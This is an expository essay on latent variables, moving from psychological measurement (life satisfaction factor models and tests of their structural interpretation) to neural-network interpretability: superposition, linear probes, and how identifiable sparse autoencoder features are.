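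Two things might also fill the role equally well. Suppose a passing mood and a settled judgment about one's life each respond to circumstances, influence all five answers and affect health. In 1970 and 1972, Lewis thought that a name defined by a role that two things fill would refer to nothing. He argued that scientists hope for theories that are true of only one set of things, and said he knew of no reason why they shouldn't. By 1994 he thought it might be better to say that the name refers ambiguously to both. According to *Humility and Constraints on O-Language*, he eventually conceded, without worry, that there would be more than one candidate even if only the most fundamental properties counted. But a psychologist who wants to improve people's health should worry, because a treatment that lifts the mood may leave the judgment unchanged.

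### Summaries and hypothetical causes

A term defined by its role may refer to a real cause or just summarize observed regularities. In *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) complained that psychologists confused the two. They call a term an *intervening variable* if it adds nothing to the observed laws, and a *hypothetical construct* if it refers to an unobserved thing or process.

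Their examples from physics are electrical resistance and the electron. To state a wire's resistance is only to say how much current a given voltage will produce in it. The claim that electrons exist means more than any list of measurements. The law that a gas's pressure times its volume is constant at a given temperature differs in the same way from the theory that gases consist of small moving particles. The theory, with some further assumptions, implies the law, but the law doesn't imply the theory, since something other than particles might obey it.

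MacCorquodale and Meehl discuss "habit strength", which the psychologist Clark Hull used to predict how strongly an animal responds after training. In Hull's equation, habit strength is the product of four terms, which depend on the number of rewards, the size of the reward, the delay before it, and the timing of the stimulus and the response. A psychologist could group these terms in any way and name the product of each group. Four terms can be grouped in fifteen ways, so MacCorquodale and Meehl count fifteen equivalent sets of intervening variables. There is no point in asking which set is real, because all fifteen make the same predictions. But if Hull means that habit strength is a state of the nervous system, his theory could be false even if the equation is perfectly accurate. MacCorquodale and Meehl call this additional claim *surplus meaning*.

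Someone who uses "life satisfaction" only as a name for the total of the five ratings is using an intervening variable. Lewis's definition describes a hypothetical construct, because it requires that something produces the answers. Many psychologists find that one factor fits the answers and then, without new evidence, treat the total score as a measure of a single cause that affects people's health. This step from an intervening variable to a hypothetical construct adds surplus meaning, which has implications for data that the factor analysis didn't use.

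### Deriving a test

*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2022) distinguishes a *basic* factor model, which only describes how the indicators depend on the latent variable, from a *structural* one. In a structural model, the indicators have no effects on anything else, and other variables can affect them only through the latent variable. The claim that a factor model is structural, called the *structural interpretation*, can be false even if the basic model fits perfectly.

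Suppose a counseling program raises average life satisfaction by 0.5 units, and two of the questions have loadings of 0.8 and 0.6. If the program affects the answers only through life satisfaction, it must raise them by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so each effect divided by its loading is 0.5. If the program instead raises the first answer by 0.40 and leaves the second unchanged, it can't be working through life satisfaction alone.

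This holds for any variable Z, such as whether someone took part in a program, or whether she was alive four years later. Under the structural interpretation, once we know a person's life satisfaction η, knowing Z tells us nothing more about her answers. If each indicator has an average of 0, then

E(X_i | Z = z) = E[E(X_i | η, Z = z) | Z = z]

= E[E(X_i | η) | Z = z]

= λ_i E(η | Z = z).

The first line finds the average answer at each level of η and then averages over the levels found among people with Z = z. The second line uses the structural interpretation to drop Z from the inner average. The third line uses the factor model, in which the average answer at a given η is λ_i η. Subtracting the result for one group from the result for another, and dividing by the loading, gives

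[E(X_i | Z = 1) − E(X_i | Z = 0)] / λ_i = E(η | Z = 1) − E(η | Z = 0).

Nobody can observe the right-hand side, but it is the same for every indicator. Researchers can estimate the averages and loadings on the left-hand side, so they can check whether the left-hand side is equal for all five questions.

The equality must hold even if Z and life satisfaction are correlated for some other reason. Suppose poverty makes people less satisfied and also shortens their lives, while life satisfaction has no effect on survival. People who die will then have given lower ratings than those who survive. As long as poverty affects the ratings only through life satisfaction, the gaps will still be proportional to the loadings. Researchers can therefore test the structural interpretation without finding out whether life satisfaction affects survival, which is much harder.

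VanderWeele and Vansteelandt turn this into two statistical tests. The first estimates the loadings from the correlations among the answers and assumes the errors in the answers are independent. With five questions and two groups, the equality imposes four constraints, so the test statistic has four degrees of freedom. If the constraints hold, the statistic will exceed 9.5 in 5% of large samples.

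The second test doesn't need the loadings, but it requires at least three groups. The ratio of the gaps on two questions must be the same for every pair of groups. If groups A and B differ by 0.4 on one question and 0.3 on another, and A and C differ by 0.8 on the first, then A and C must differ by 0.6 on the second.

### Life satisfaction and mortality

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the tests to the *Satisfaction with Life Scale*, the five-statement questionnaire. An earlier study had followed 12,998 participants in the US Health and Retirement Study, whose average age was 66, for four years. After adjusting for wealth, health, personality and many other differences, the researchers found that people with total scores in the top third were 0.74 times as likely to die as those in the bottom third. They also analyzed each statement separately.

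| Statement, in short | Risk ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Life is near the ideal | 0.75 | 0.61–0.91 |
| Living conditions are excellent | 0.79 | 0.66–0.95 |
| Satisfied with life | 0.72 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Has obtained what matters most | 0.85 | 0.73–0.99 |
| Would live the same life again | 0.98 | 0.83–1.16 |

People who agreed with any of the first four statements were less likely to die, while agreement with the fifth made almost no difference. This alone doesn't refute the structural interpretation, because the confidence intervals overlap and a statement with a low loading would have a ratio closer to 1 even if a single cause accounted for all five associations.

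The formal test, which accounts for the loadings, clearly rejected the structural interpretation. For the 12,135 people with complete records, the statistic was 57.25 on four degrees of freedom. If the model were correct, a value this large would occur about once in a hundred billion samples.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's 2020 preprint gives a value of 67.23, also on four degrees of freedom, from a different test. That test assumed that a person's five answers are independent among people with the same survival outcome. This assumption fails if life satisfaction influences all five answers, because people with the same outcome still differ in how satisfied they are. The published figure is more reliable, but both tests lead to the same conclusion.

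For the second test, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt divided 10,362 people into four groups by whether they died and whether they had exercised at least weekly some years earlier. The test statistic was 141.73 on eight degrees of freedom, where a value above 15.5 would be unusual. The rejection therefore doesn't depend on how they estimated the loadings.

### What could explain the rejection

The statements may measure different things that affect survival differently. The answers themselves are unlikely to affect anyone's health, but the conditions of someone's life might, even if her regrets do not. A common cause could also produce all five answers while only one of the things they measure affects survival. Suppose every loading is 0.8, so any two answers have a correlation of 0.64, and only what the first statement measures matters for survival. The total score would still predict deaths.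 But the gap between survivors and those who died would be about 64% as large on each of the other four statements as on the first, while the structural interpretation requires all five gaps to be equal. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that someone who studied only the total would miss this, and they recommend also analyzing the statements one by one.

Both tests assume that the average answer rises linearly with the latent variable, so a failure of that assumption might also explain the rejection. Suppose everyone with below-average satisfaction gives the lowest rating on one question, so that it records differences only among more satisfied people. Two groups below the average may then differ on the other questions but not on this one, while two groups above the average would differ on all of them. These gaps would violate the equality even if a single variable produced every answer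 and carried every causal relation.

VanderWeele's *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis* describes a simulation in which one variable generated six indicators with equal loadings. Three indicators recorded almost no differences in the lower half of the variable's range, and the other three almost none in the upper half. With 1,000 simulated people, a test overwhelmingly rejected the linear model with one factor, while a model with two factors fitted well, even though one variable had generated the data. Ratings from 1 to 7 also have a floor and a ceiling, so the form of the questions could explain part of the result for life satisfaction. The published test doesn't separate this effect from a difference in causal role.

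The risk ratios, which range from 0.72 to 0.98, are better evidence than the test statistic that the difference is large enough to matter. With more than 12,000 people, the test could detect even a small departure from the structural interpretation, so the size of the statistic doesn't measure how wrong that interpretation is.

In Lewis's terms, the result is evidence that nothing perfectly fills the role in the definition, though something might come close. If researchers dropped the statement about regret, the remaining four might reflect a single cause of the required kind. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt warn that these four might relate similarly to mortality but differently to other outcomes, or respond differently to a treatment. They don't think psychologists should abandon the scale, which can be a good summary of how people judge their lives.

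A test may fail to reject the structural interpretation because the study was small, or because Z is unrelated to all of the answers, in which case every gap is 0 and the equality holds trivially. Several causes could also happen to produce gaps in the right proportions. For instance, the mutualism model, in which abilities help each other develop, could pass if a program improved all the abilities equally. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt think that passing many tests, with different treatments and outcomes, would be good evidence for a structural model but would not prove it.

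Treatments can also make a single factor stop fitting a questionnaire that it fit when psychologists developed it. Suppose half the population receives a treatment that raises the answers to the first two questions by one unit each and doesn't affect the other three. If people receive it regardless of how satisfied they are, the treatment adds 1 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 to the covariance between the first two answers, because 0.25 is the variance of a variable that is 0 for half the people and 1 for the other half. It adds nothing to the other covariances, so a single factor may no longer fit. If the model had been structural, no treatment could have changed the answers to the first two questions without affecting the other three.

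### Treatments that change several things

To find out whether life satisfaction improves health, researchers would ideally change life satisfaction and nothing else. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are usually both *fat-handed*, meaning they change several variables at once, and *soft*, meaning they influence a variable without fixing its value. Therapy may make people more satisfied with their lives, but it may also get them to exercise and see their friends. Their circumstances will also continue to affect how satisfied they are.

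Suppose a program raises average life satisfaction by 0.5 units and exercise by one hour a week, and that health improves by 0.3 units. If b is the effect of one unit of life satisfaction and c that of one hour of exercise, and the effects add up, then

0.5b + c = 0.3.

Life satisfaction might explain all of the improvement (b = 0.6, c = 0) or none of it (b = 0, c = 0.3). Adding participants would make the estimate of the total improvement, 0.3, more precise, but it wouldn't show which of these is true.

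A second program with a different mixture of effects would let the researchers solve for b and c. If it also raises life satisfaction by 0.5 but adds three hours of exercise, and health improves by 0.5, then 0.5b + 3c = 0.5. Combined with the first equation, this gives b = 0.4 and c = 0.1. But this works only if the researchers know what each program changed. They measure life satisfaction with a questionnaire, and a program might teach people to describe their lives more positively without making them more satisfied. The programs may also have changed something nobody measured, such as sleep, which would add another unknown to both equations.

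Softness is a less serious problem. If a program raised life satisfaction slightly and changed nothing else directly, a resulting improvement in health would be good evidence that life satisfaction affects health, even though the program didn't set anyone's life satisfaction to a specific level. Eronen also objects that researchers can realistically hold other influences constant only for groups, for example by assigning people to a program at random, so even a well-run trial doesn't establish the effect on any particular member. An average improvement of 0.4 might mean that everyone improved by 0.4, or that half improved by 0.8 and the rest not at all.

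### Recovering hidden variables from interventions

In 2018, Eronen thought there were no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from interventions that are both fat-handed and soft. Researchers in *causal representation learning*, which aims to recover hidden causes from data, have since proved what different kinds of intervention can reveal. In their setting, the hidden variables may affect each other, and they jointly determine the observations through an unknown mixing function. The researcher has one dataset from the undisturbed system and others collected under interventions on the hidden variables.

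Suppose that stress affects how long people sleep, and that a researcher observes neither. She has two physiological readings that depend on both, and the mixing function is reversible, so the readings would determine stress and sleep if she knew the function. In one of her datasets, an intervention has raised everyone's stress by one unit without changing how sleep depends on stress. The probability of a pair of readings depends on the probability of the stress level, the probability of the amount of sleep given that stress, and how much the mixing function stretches the space. The last two are the same in both datasets and cancel when she compares them. If stress is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and its average rises from 0 to 1,

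log p₁(x) − log p₀(x) = log p₁(stress) − log p₀(stress) = stress − ½.

The left-hand side contains only the probabilities of her readings, which she can estimate, so she can calculate each person's stress without measuring it.

To recover sleep, the researcher needs a different kind of intervention, a *perfect* one, which cuts a variable off from its usual causes, as if an experimenter decided by lottery how long each person sleeps. Sleep is then independent of stress in the resulting data. She looks for any second quantity that is also independent of stress and that, together with stress, determines the readings. Among people with the same stress, this quantity must always rise with sleep or always fall with it, because otherwise two amounts of sleep would give the same readings. Since both sleep and the new quantity are independent of stress, each percentile of sleep must correspond to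 the same value of the new quantity at every level of stress. The new quantity is therefore sleep, though possibly on a different scale.

A soft intervention would not be enough. Suppose that

sleep = −0.5 × stress + other influences,

and that the intervention changes only the other influences, for example by making bedrooms quieter. A rival theory could then replace sleep with the quantity "sleep + 0.5 × stress", which is just the other influences. This quantity fits both datasets equally well, and stress has no effect on it. The researcher therefore can't tell whether stress affects the second hidden variable at all. The lottery would settle the matter, because the rival quantity would have a covariance of 0.5 with stress in that dataset, while sleep would have none. But she has to know that it was a lottery. If she mistook the quieter bedrooms for a perfect intervention, she would look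 for a quantity that is independent of stress and find the rival instead of sleep.

Fat-handed interventions cause a different error. If an intervention raises both stress and the other influences by one unit, and both are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, the comparison of the two datasets gives

stress + other influences − 1.

A researcher who assumes that the intervention changed a single variable would identify this sum as that variable.

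The theorems extend this reasoning to any number of hidden variables. Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that if both the mixing function and the effects among the hidden variables are linear, one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify them. They also showed that if even one variable lacks an intervention, other models can fit the data equally well. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this dependence on the available interventions with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Someone with a magnet can tell them apart, but someone who can only look at them, weigh them or pick them up can't.

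Ahuja and colleagues, also in 2023, allowed polynomial mixing functions and made no assumptions about how the hidden variables affect each other. Their interventions hold a variable constant. With a polynomial mixing function, the quantities in any rival model of the same kind are weighted sums of the true variables, plus a constant. In the dataset where stress is constant, one of the rival quantities must be constant too. Sleep still varies there, so that quantity can't include sleep and must be stress on another scale.

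In the same year, von Kügelgen and colleagues assumed no particular form for the mixing function or the causal effects, and didn't assume that the researcher knows which hidden variables affect which others. For two hidden variables, one perfect intervention on each is enough to identify them, provided that the distributions don't happen to match in a way that makes a wrong solution look correct. For more variables, their proof uses two different perfect interventions on each. Varıcı and colleagues later showed that the researcher doesn't need to know which two interventions targeted the same variable.

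| Theorem | Mixing function | Interventions | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | One perfect intervention per variable | Order and unit of measurement |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | One per variable, holding it constant | Order, unit and zero point |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any smooth, reversible function | Two perfect interventions per variable, or one if there are only two variables | Order and any reversible change of scale |

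Suppose a variable is identifiable only up to a reversible change of scale. Once the researcher knows which end of the scale means more stress, the data can show that Jane is more stressed than John, but not that the difference between them is twice the difference between John and Peter. The theorems also don't establish what the variable represents, so a researcher has to decide that it is stress by looking at what changes it and what it changes.

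Every intervention in the table acts on one hidden variable at a time, which Eronen doubts psychologists can do. Joshi and colleagues describe a later result that relaxes this requirement. It uses pairs of observations that differ in an unknown number of concepts, and recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, if the changes are diverse enough. But life satisfaction and exercise would still be inseparable if every program changed them in the same proportion.

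The theorems in the table also assume that the observations determine the hidden variables exactly. This may be nearly true of an image, whose thousands of pixels depend on a few properties of the scene, but it is not true of a five-question questionnaire. Factor indeterminacy would therefore remain even if psychologists could assign levels of life satisfaction at random.

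## Latents in a neural network: directions that can be read

An engineer with a complete record of a network's activations still has to find out which directions later layers respond to and what those directions mean. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two ways to do this. Researchers can start from a concept, such as truth, and search for the part of the network that corresponds to it, usually with a probe. Or they can split the activations into parts without any concept in mind, usually with an SAE, and then work out what each part does. Both methods generally assume that concepts correspond to directions.

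### More features than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis turns this assumption into an equation. In the version that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work with, an activation h is a weighted sum of directions:

h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_M a_M.

Each a_i is the direction for one feature, such as whether a text mentions cats, and z_i is how strongly that feature is present. For a given input, only a few of the z_i are nonzero.

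Early evidence came from representations of single words. In 2013, researchers found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if both pairs differed along one direction for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that such regularities depend heavily on the test. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

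The number of features, M, may be much larger than the number of entries in h. The hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions is called *superposition*. One reason to expect it, given in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), is that language models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) in at most a few thousand dimensions.

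A small example shows how this can work. Three features can share an activation with two entries if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), a_3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

| Features present | Activation | Reading along a_1 | Along a_2 | Along a_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
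| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is present, a later layer can recover it perfectly by setting any negative values among the three readings to zero. If two equally strong features are present, the layer recovers each at half its correct strength, and if all three are, they cancel out. Superposition therefore causes little error only when the features rarely occur together.

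Interference is much weaker in larger spaces. With two random directions in 1,000 dimensions, a unit along one typically produces a reading of about 0.03 along the other, compared with 0.5 here. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the network both stores and reads them linearly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) states that superposition definitely occurs in some small artificial networks. Barez and colleagues still describe it as a hypothesis for large language models.

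### Circles and spirals

Some concepts need more than one direction. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers arranged in a spiral in three models doing two-digit addition.

Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle and each later day is about 51 degrees further around. Moving ahead three days is then the same rotation from any starting day, and Sunday is next to Monday, which it couldn't be if the week were laid out in order on a line. A single direction loses this structure because different days can have the same reading. For example, Tuesday and Sunday both have a reading of 0.62 along (1, 0).

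*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) offers a reasonable defense of linear representations. It accepts that the days of the week as a whole may not lie along one dimension, but argues that each day is still a linearly separable point. In the example, Monday has a reading of 1 along (1, 0) and no other day exceeds 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. Six more directions would pick out the other days. But seven separate directions leave out the order of the days, which a network needs to calculate dates. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) adds that linear features can themselves form nonlinear structures if their strengths are strongly correlated, so finding a curve does not rule out linear features.

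*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) agrees with Barez and colleagues that the evidence counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. The weak form, which covers only some features, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that it doesn't cover a given counterexample. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend testing one feature at a time, in a named layer of a named model and on a specified set of inputs. Results can differ between quite similar features. In two language models, researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, which often appear together in the training text, but not between companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often.

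### What a probe can read

A *linear probe* tests one such claim. The engineer collects activations, labels each one according to whether the input has some property, and adjusts the weights v and the constant b until the score

v · h + b

predicts the labels as well as possible. She then checks the predictions on new inputs. If they are accurate, v is a direction from which she can read the property.

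Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the property is defined. Lee and colleagues describe probes of a small language model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes that distinguished "my" pieces from "your" pieces, from the point of view of the player about to move, were right 99% of the time, while probes that distinguished black pieces from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time. The second result alone would look like evidence against a linear representation. A person can easily convert between the two descriptions, but a linear probe can't. If 1 stands for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and 1 or −1 indicates whether black or white is to move, then the color of a piece is the product of these two numbers. A linear probe can't multiply them because it only computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

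An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Consider a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its middle layer has three units:

u = x + y, w = x + y, t = z,

and its output is u + t. The unit w has no outgoing connections. For the inputs 1, 2 and 4, the middle layer contains (3, 3, 4) and the output is 7. A probe can read x + y from w with perfect accuracy, although changing w to any other number would leave the output at 7.

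The probe's weights are not unique. The weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) all predict x + y perfectly because u and w never differ. A probe can also read quantities that the network never computes. For example, a probe with weights (1, 0, −1) reads x + y − z, although no part of this network subtracts anything.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a related problem. A probe may do well just by memorizing which word is which. In 2019, researchers introduced *control tasks* to deal with this. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. If a probe identifies nouns with 97% accuracy but also predicts random labels with 95% accuracy, its success with nouns is weak evidence that the network represents them as a group. Control tasks would not expose the unit w, however, because w does contain the sum.

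*Amnesic probing*, from 2021, addresses use directly. Researchers find a direction with a probe, remove it from the activation, and measure how the network's performance changes. If v has length 1, the activation without that direction is

h′ = h − (v · h) v.

Removing w from (3, 3, 4) leaves the output at 7, while removing u reduces it to 4. But if the probe has found the combined direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), removing it gives (0, 0, 4) and also reduces the output to 4. The engineer would correctly conclude that the network uses something in this direction, but wouldn't learn that the w component has no effect on the output.

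The original work on amnesic probing found that a probe's accuracy need not match the importance of what it reads, according to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026). Later studies support this. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the parts of the activation that belong to the objects, but replacing those parts did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. This may be because each part contained local information that the network had not yet combined into a total.

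The gap also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether researchers can read and change a model's representation of a concept's broader category. The category was linearly readable in all four language models tested, but in one, Qwen3 14B, changing the directions often had little effect on the words the model predicted.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

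Probes find only properties for which someone has labels. An SAE needs no labels. Its *encoder* turns an activation h into a code z, and its *decoder* turns the code into a reconstruction ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each row of W_enc gives a reading along one direction, like a probe. The function σ then sets most of the readings to zero. In the original design it zeroes the negative readings, and in the newer *TopK* design it keeps only the k largest. Each column of W_dec is a direction, which the decoder scales by one entry of the code and adds to the reconstruction. The columns together form the *dictionary*, which usually has many more directions than h has entries.

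Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small on average:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ_i |z_i|.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes large or numerous entries in the code, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

The three directions in the earlier table can serve as both the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns. If the second feature has a strength of 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73) and the readings are −1, 2 and −1. Setting the negative readings to zero gives the code (0, 2, 0), which reconstructs the activation exactly. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, interference from superposition lowers each of their readings to 0.5. The code is then (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the reconstruction has half the correct length.

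The penalty also causes errors. Suppose one feature is present with strength 1 and its latent has the value c. The loss is (1 − c)² + αc, which is smallest at c = 1 − α/2. With α = 0.2, the best value is 0.9 instead of 1, and a feature with a strength below 0.1 gets a latent value of 0. A TopK SAE avoids this shrinkage because it needs no penalty, but someone has to choose k, and the number of features varies between inputs.

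It may seem odd to call the entries of z latents, since anyone can calculate them from h. The name makes more sense if one starts from the decoder. It describes an activation as

h = W_dec z + b_dec + error,

which has the same form as a factor model, with the dictionary in place of the loadings. The SAE's designers suppose that a few hidden features produced each activation, and z is an estimate of their strengths. In this respect z resembles an IQ score. The code would not be latent under Bollen's definition that excludes any variable with an exact formula in terms of observed ones.

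The error term can be large. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The errors are also partly predictable from the activation, so they are not purely random. An explanation in terms of SAE latents may therefore omit something the network uses.

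Researchers can nevertheless use SAEs to examine a probe's direction in more detail. Tiwari and colleagues started with a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions. They ranked 16,384 SAE latents by how closely each latent's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in the latent would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings.

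They then removed groups of latents from the activation. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. Removing 54 latents from both lists changed 27%. The difference between u and w thus appears in a real model, but it is less clear-cut, because the latents that ranked high only for the probe still had more effect than random ones. The difference between the first two groups was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, on statements that had not been used to choose the latents.

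### Rotating a code

A good reconstruction doesn't determine what the individual latents are. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, show this for an autoencoder without σ, whose dictionary W has perpendicular columns of length 1. Its code is z = Wᵀh and its reconstruction is WWᵀh. Now replace W with W′ = WQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix. The new reconstruction is

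W′W′ᵀh = WQQᵀWᵀh = WWᵀh,

so it is identical for every activation. This is the same algebra as the rotation of factors. The code, however, has changed to z′ = Qᵀz. With the rotation from the six school tests, the code (3, 0) becomes (2.4, 1.8). A feature that one latent represented now involves two.

A probe that reads the whole code can work equally well after the change, because its weights can be rotated to match. But someone who inspects latents one at a time will see a different set of features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Anyone who treats z and z′ as the same representation can't also claim that a particular coordinate of z is special.

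Gupte and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. They repeatedly trained the small language model Pythia-160M on its own output and updated its SAE after each round. The updated SAE again reconstructed the activations well, and probes that used the whole code recovered. Probes that used only a few latents remained worse than before, so the information was still there but spread over more latents.

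Sparsity can rule out many rotations. In the example, the entries of (3, 0) add up to 3, while those of (2.4, 1.8) add up to 4.2, so the penalty in the loss favors the original code. Independent component analysis can also rule out rotations when features are sparse, because their distributions are non-normal.

But the sparsest code isn't always the right one. Suppose two features always occur together, with strengths of 4 and 3. The same rotation turns (4, 3) into (5, 0), so the penalty is now lower for a single latent that mixes them. Peng and colleagues compare this to a person who only ever sees a tree by a sidewalk. She could save effort by using the word "sidewalktree", and would need separate words only to describe a tree or a sidewalk alone.

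### When the dictionary is unique

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which sparsity determines the whole dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses the *spark condition*, which requires that different codes with at most k nonzero entries produce different activations. The three directions from the superposition example satisfy it for k = 1 but violate it for k = 2 if negative values are possible, because (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) both produce (0.5, 0.87).

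If two dictionaries satisfy the condition and both reconstruct a suitable collection of activations exactly, with at most k latents each, they must be the same up to the order and scale of their directions. For a dictionary of size m, the theorem uses a collection of k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents from m. With only 16 latents and k = 3, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800 activations. Song and colleagues simulated a dictionary of this size with 50,000 activations, and a TopK SAE still recovered the true directions almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.97. An easy case therefore needs less data than the theorem uses, but real SAEs have thousands of latents and never reconstruct every activation exactly.

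Peng and colleagues prove a related result that also covers dictionaries of other sizes. If activations are sparse sums of sufficiently distinct directions, and every combination of K features occurs with enough variation in strength, then any smaller dictionary that describes all activations exactly must use at least twice as many latents for some of them. This would distinguish the true features from smaller dictionaries, but only if the true features exist. The theorem assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so it can't be evidence for it.

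Even a fixed dictionary may leave the codes undetermined. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally accurately while choosing different latents for the same input. They also prove that both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique, up to order and sign, if the following conditions hold:

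- The reconstruction error is small.
- The directions in the observed combinations of latents are close to perpendicular.
- No two latents always occur together.
- The strengths of the latents vary enough.

Nelson and colleagues changed the design of the SAE to meet these conditions and trained it repeatedly. With artificial data made from 4,096 known features, 99.7% of the latents active in either of two runs for a given input were active in both, compared with 11% for an ordinary TopK SAE. For Pythia-160M, the same design reached only 38%, slightly below the TopK SAE's 40%, although it reconstructed the activations better. Merely allowing negative values in the code gave the highest agreement, 63%. They attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to training, which may not find the best solution even when that solution is unique.

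### Different seeds, different latents

The random numbers at the start of training depend on a *seed*. If SAEs recovered a network's true features, changing the seed should at most change the order of the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same activations with different seeds. They paired the latents of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and the decoder both gave it the same partner, with a *cosine similarity* of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

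For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across training runs. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of eight others. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. So a clear interpretation is not evidence that another run would find the same latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a network uses.

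Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Pythia-160M. This figure is the average cosine similarity between paired latents, not the share of latents that matched. The average would also be 0.80 if 60% of pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5. They also chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results, so other users may see less agreement.

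The most frequently active latents were the most reliable, with an average similarity of 0.96 across runs, compared with 0.51 for the rarest. A language model also rated how similar the descriptions of paired latents were, on a scale from 1 to 10. The group of pairs with the most similar directions averaged 8.3, and the group with the least similar averaged 1.7. Paired latents with highly similar directions therefore usually responded to similar text.

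The studies disagree about which design is more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than the original design with a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found the original design more consistent, but its reconstructions were worse. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. With k = 64, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. In the original design, about 80% were stable and almost none were unstable.

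Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents rarely reappeared individually but together covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. They reproduced this in a simulation with 80 features spread across 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the first group almost every time, while a latent for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. A plane has only two dimensions, so an SAE can describe activations in it with many different sets of directions. In such cases, only the region is identifiable, not the individual latents. More training doesn't necessarily help, since about 8% of the latents in GPT-2 were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

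Peng and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation for the variation. They prove that, under their assumptions, an SAE too small to represent every feature will recover the most common ones, and that larger SAEs will keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that convert a text into a single vector. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% had a match in all five larger sizes, which went up to 131,000 latents. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26–59% of latents matched.

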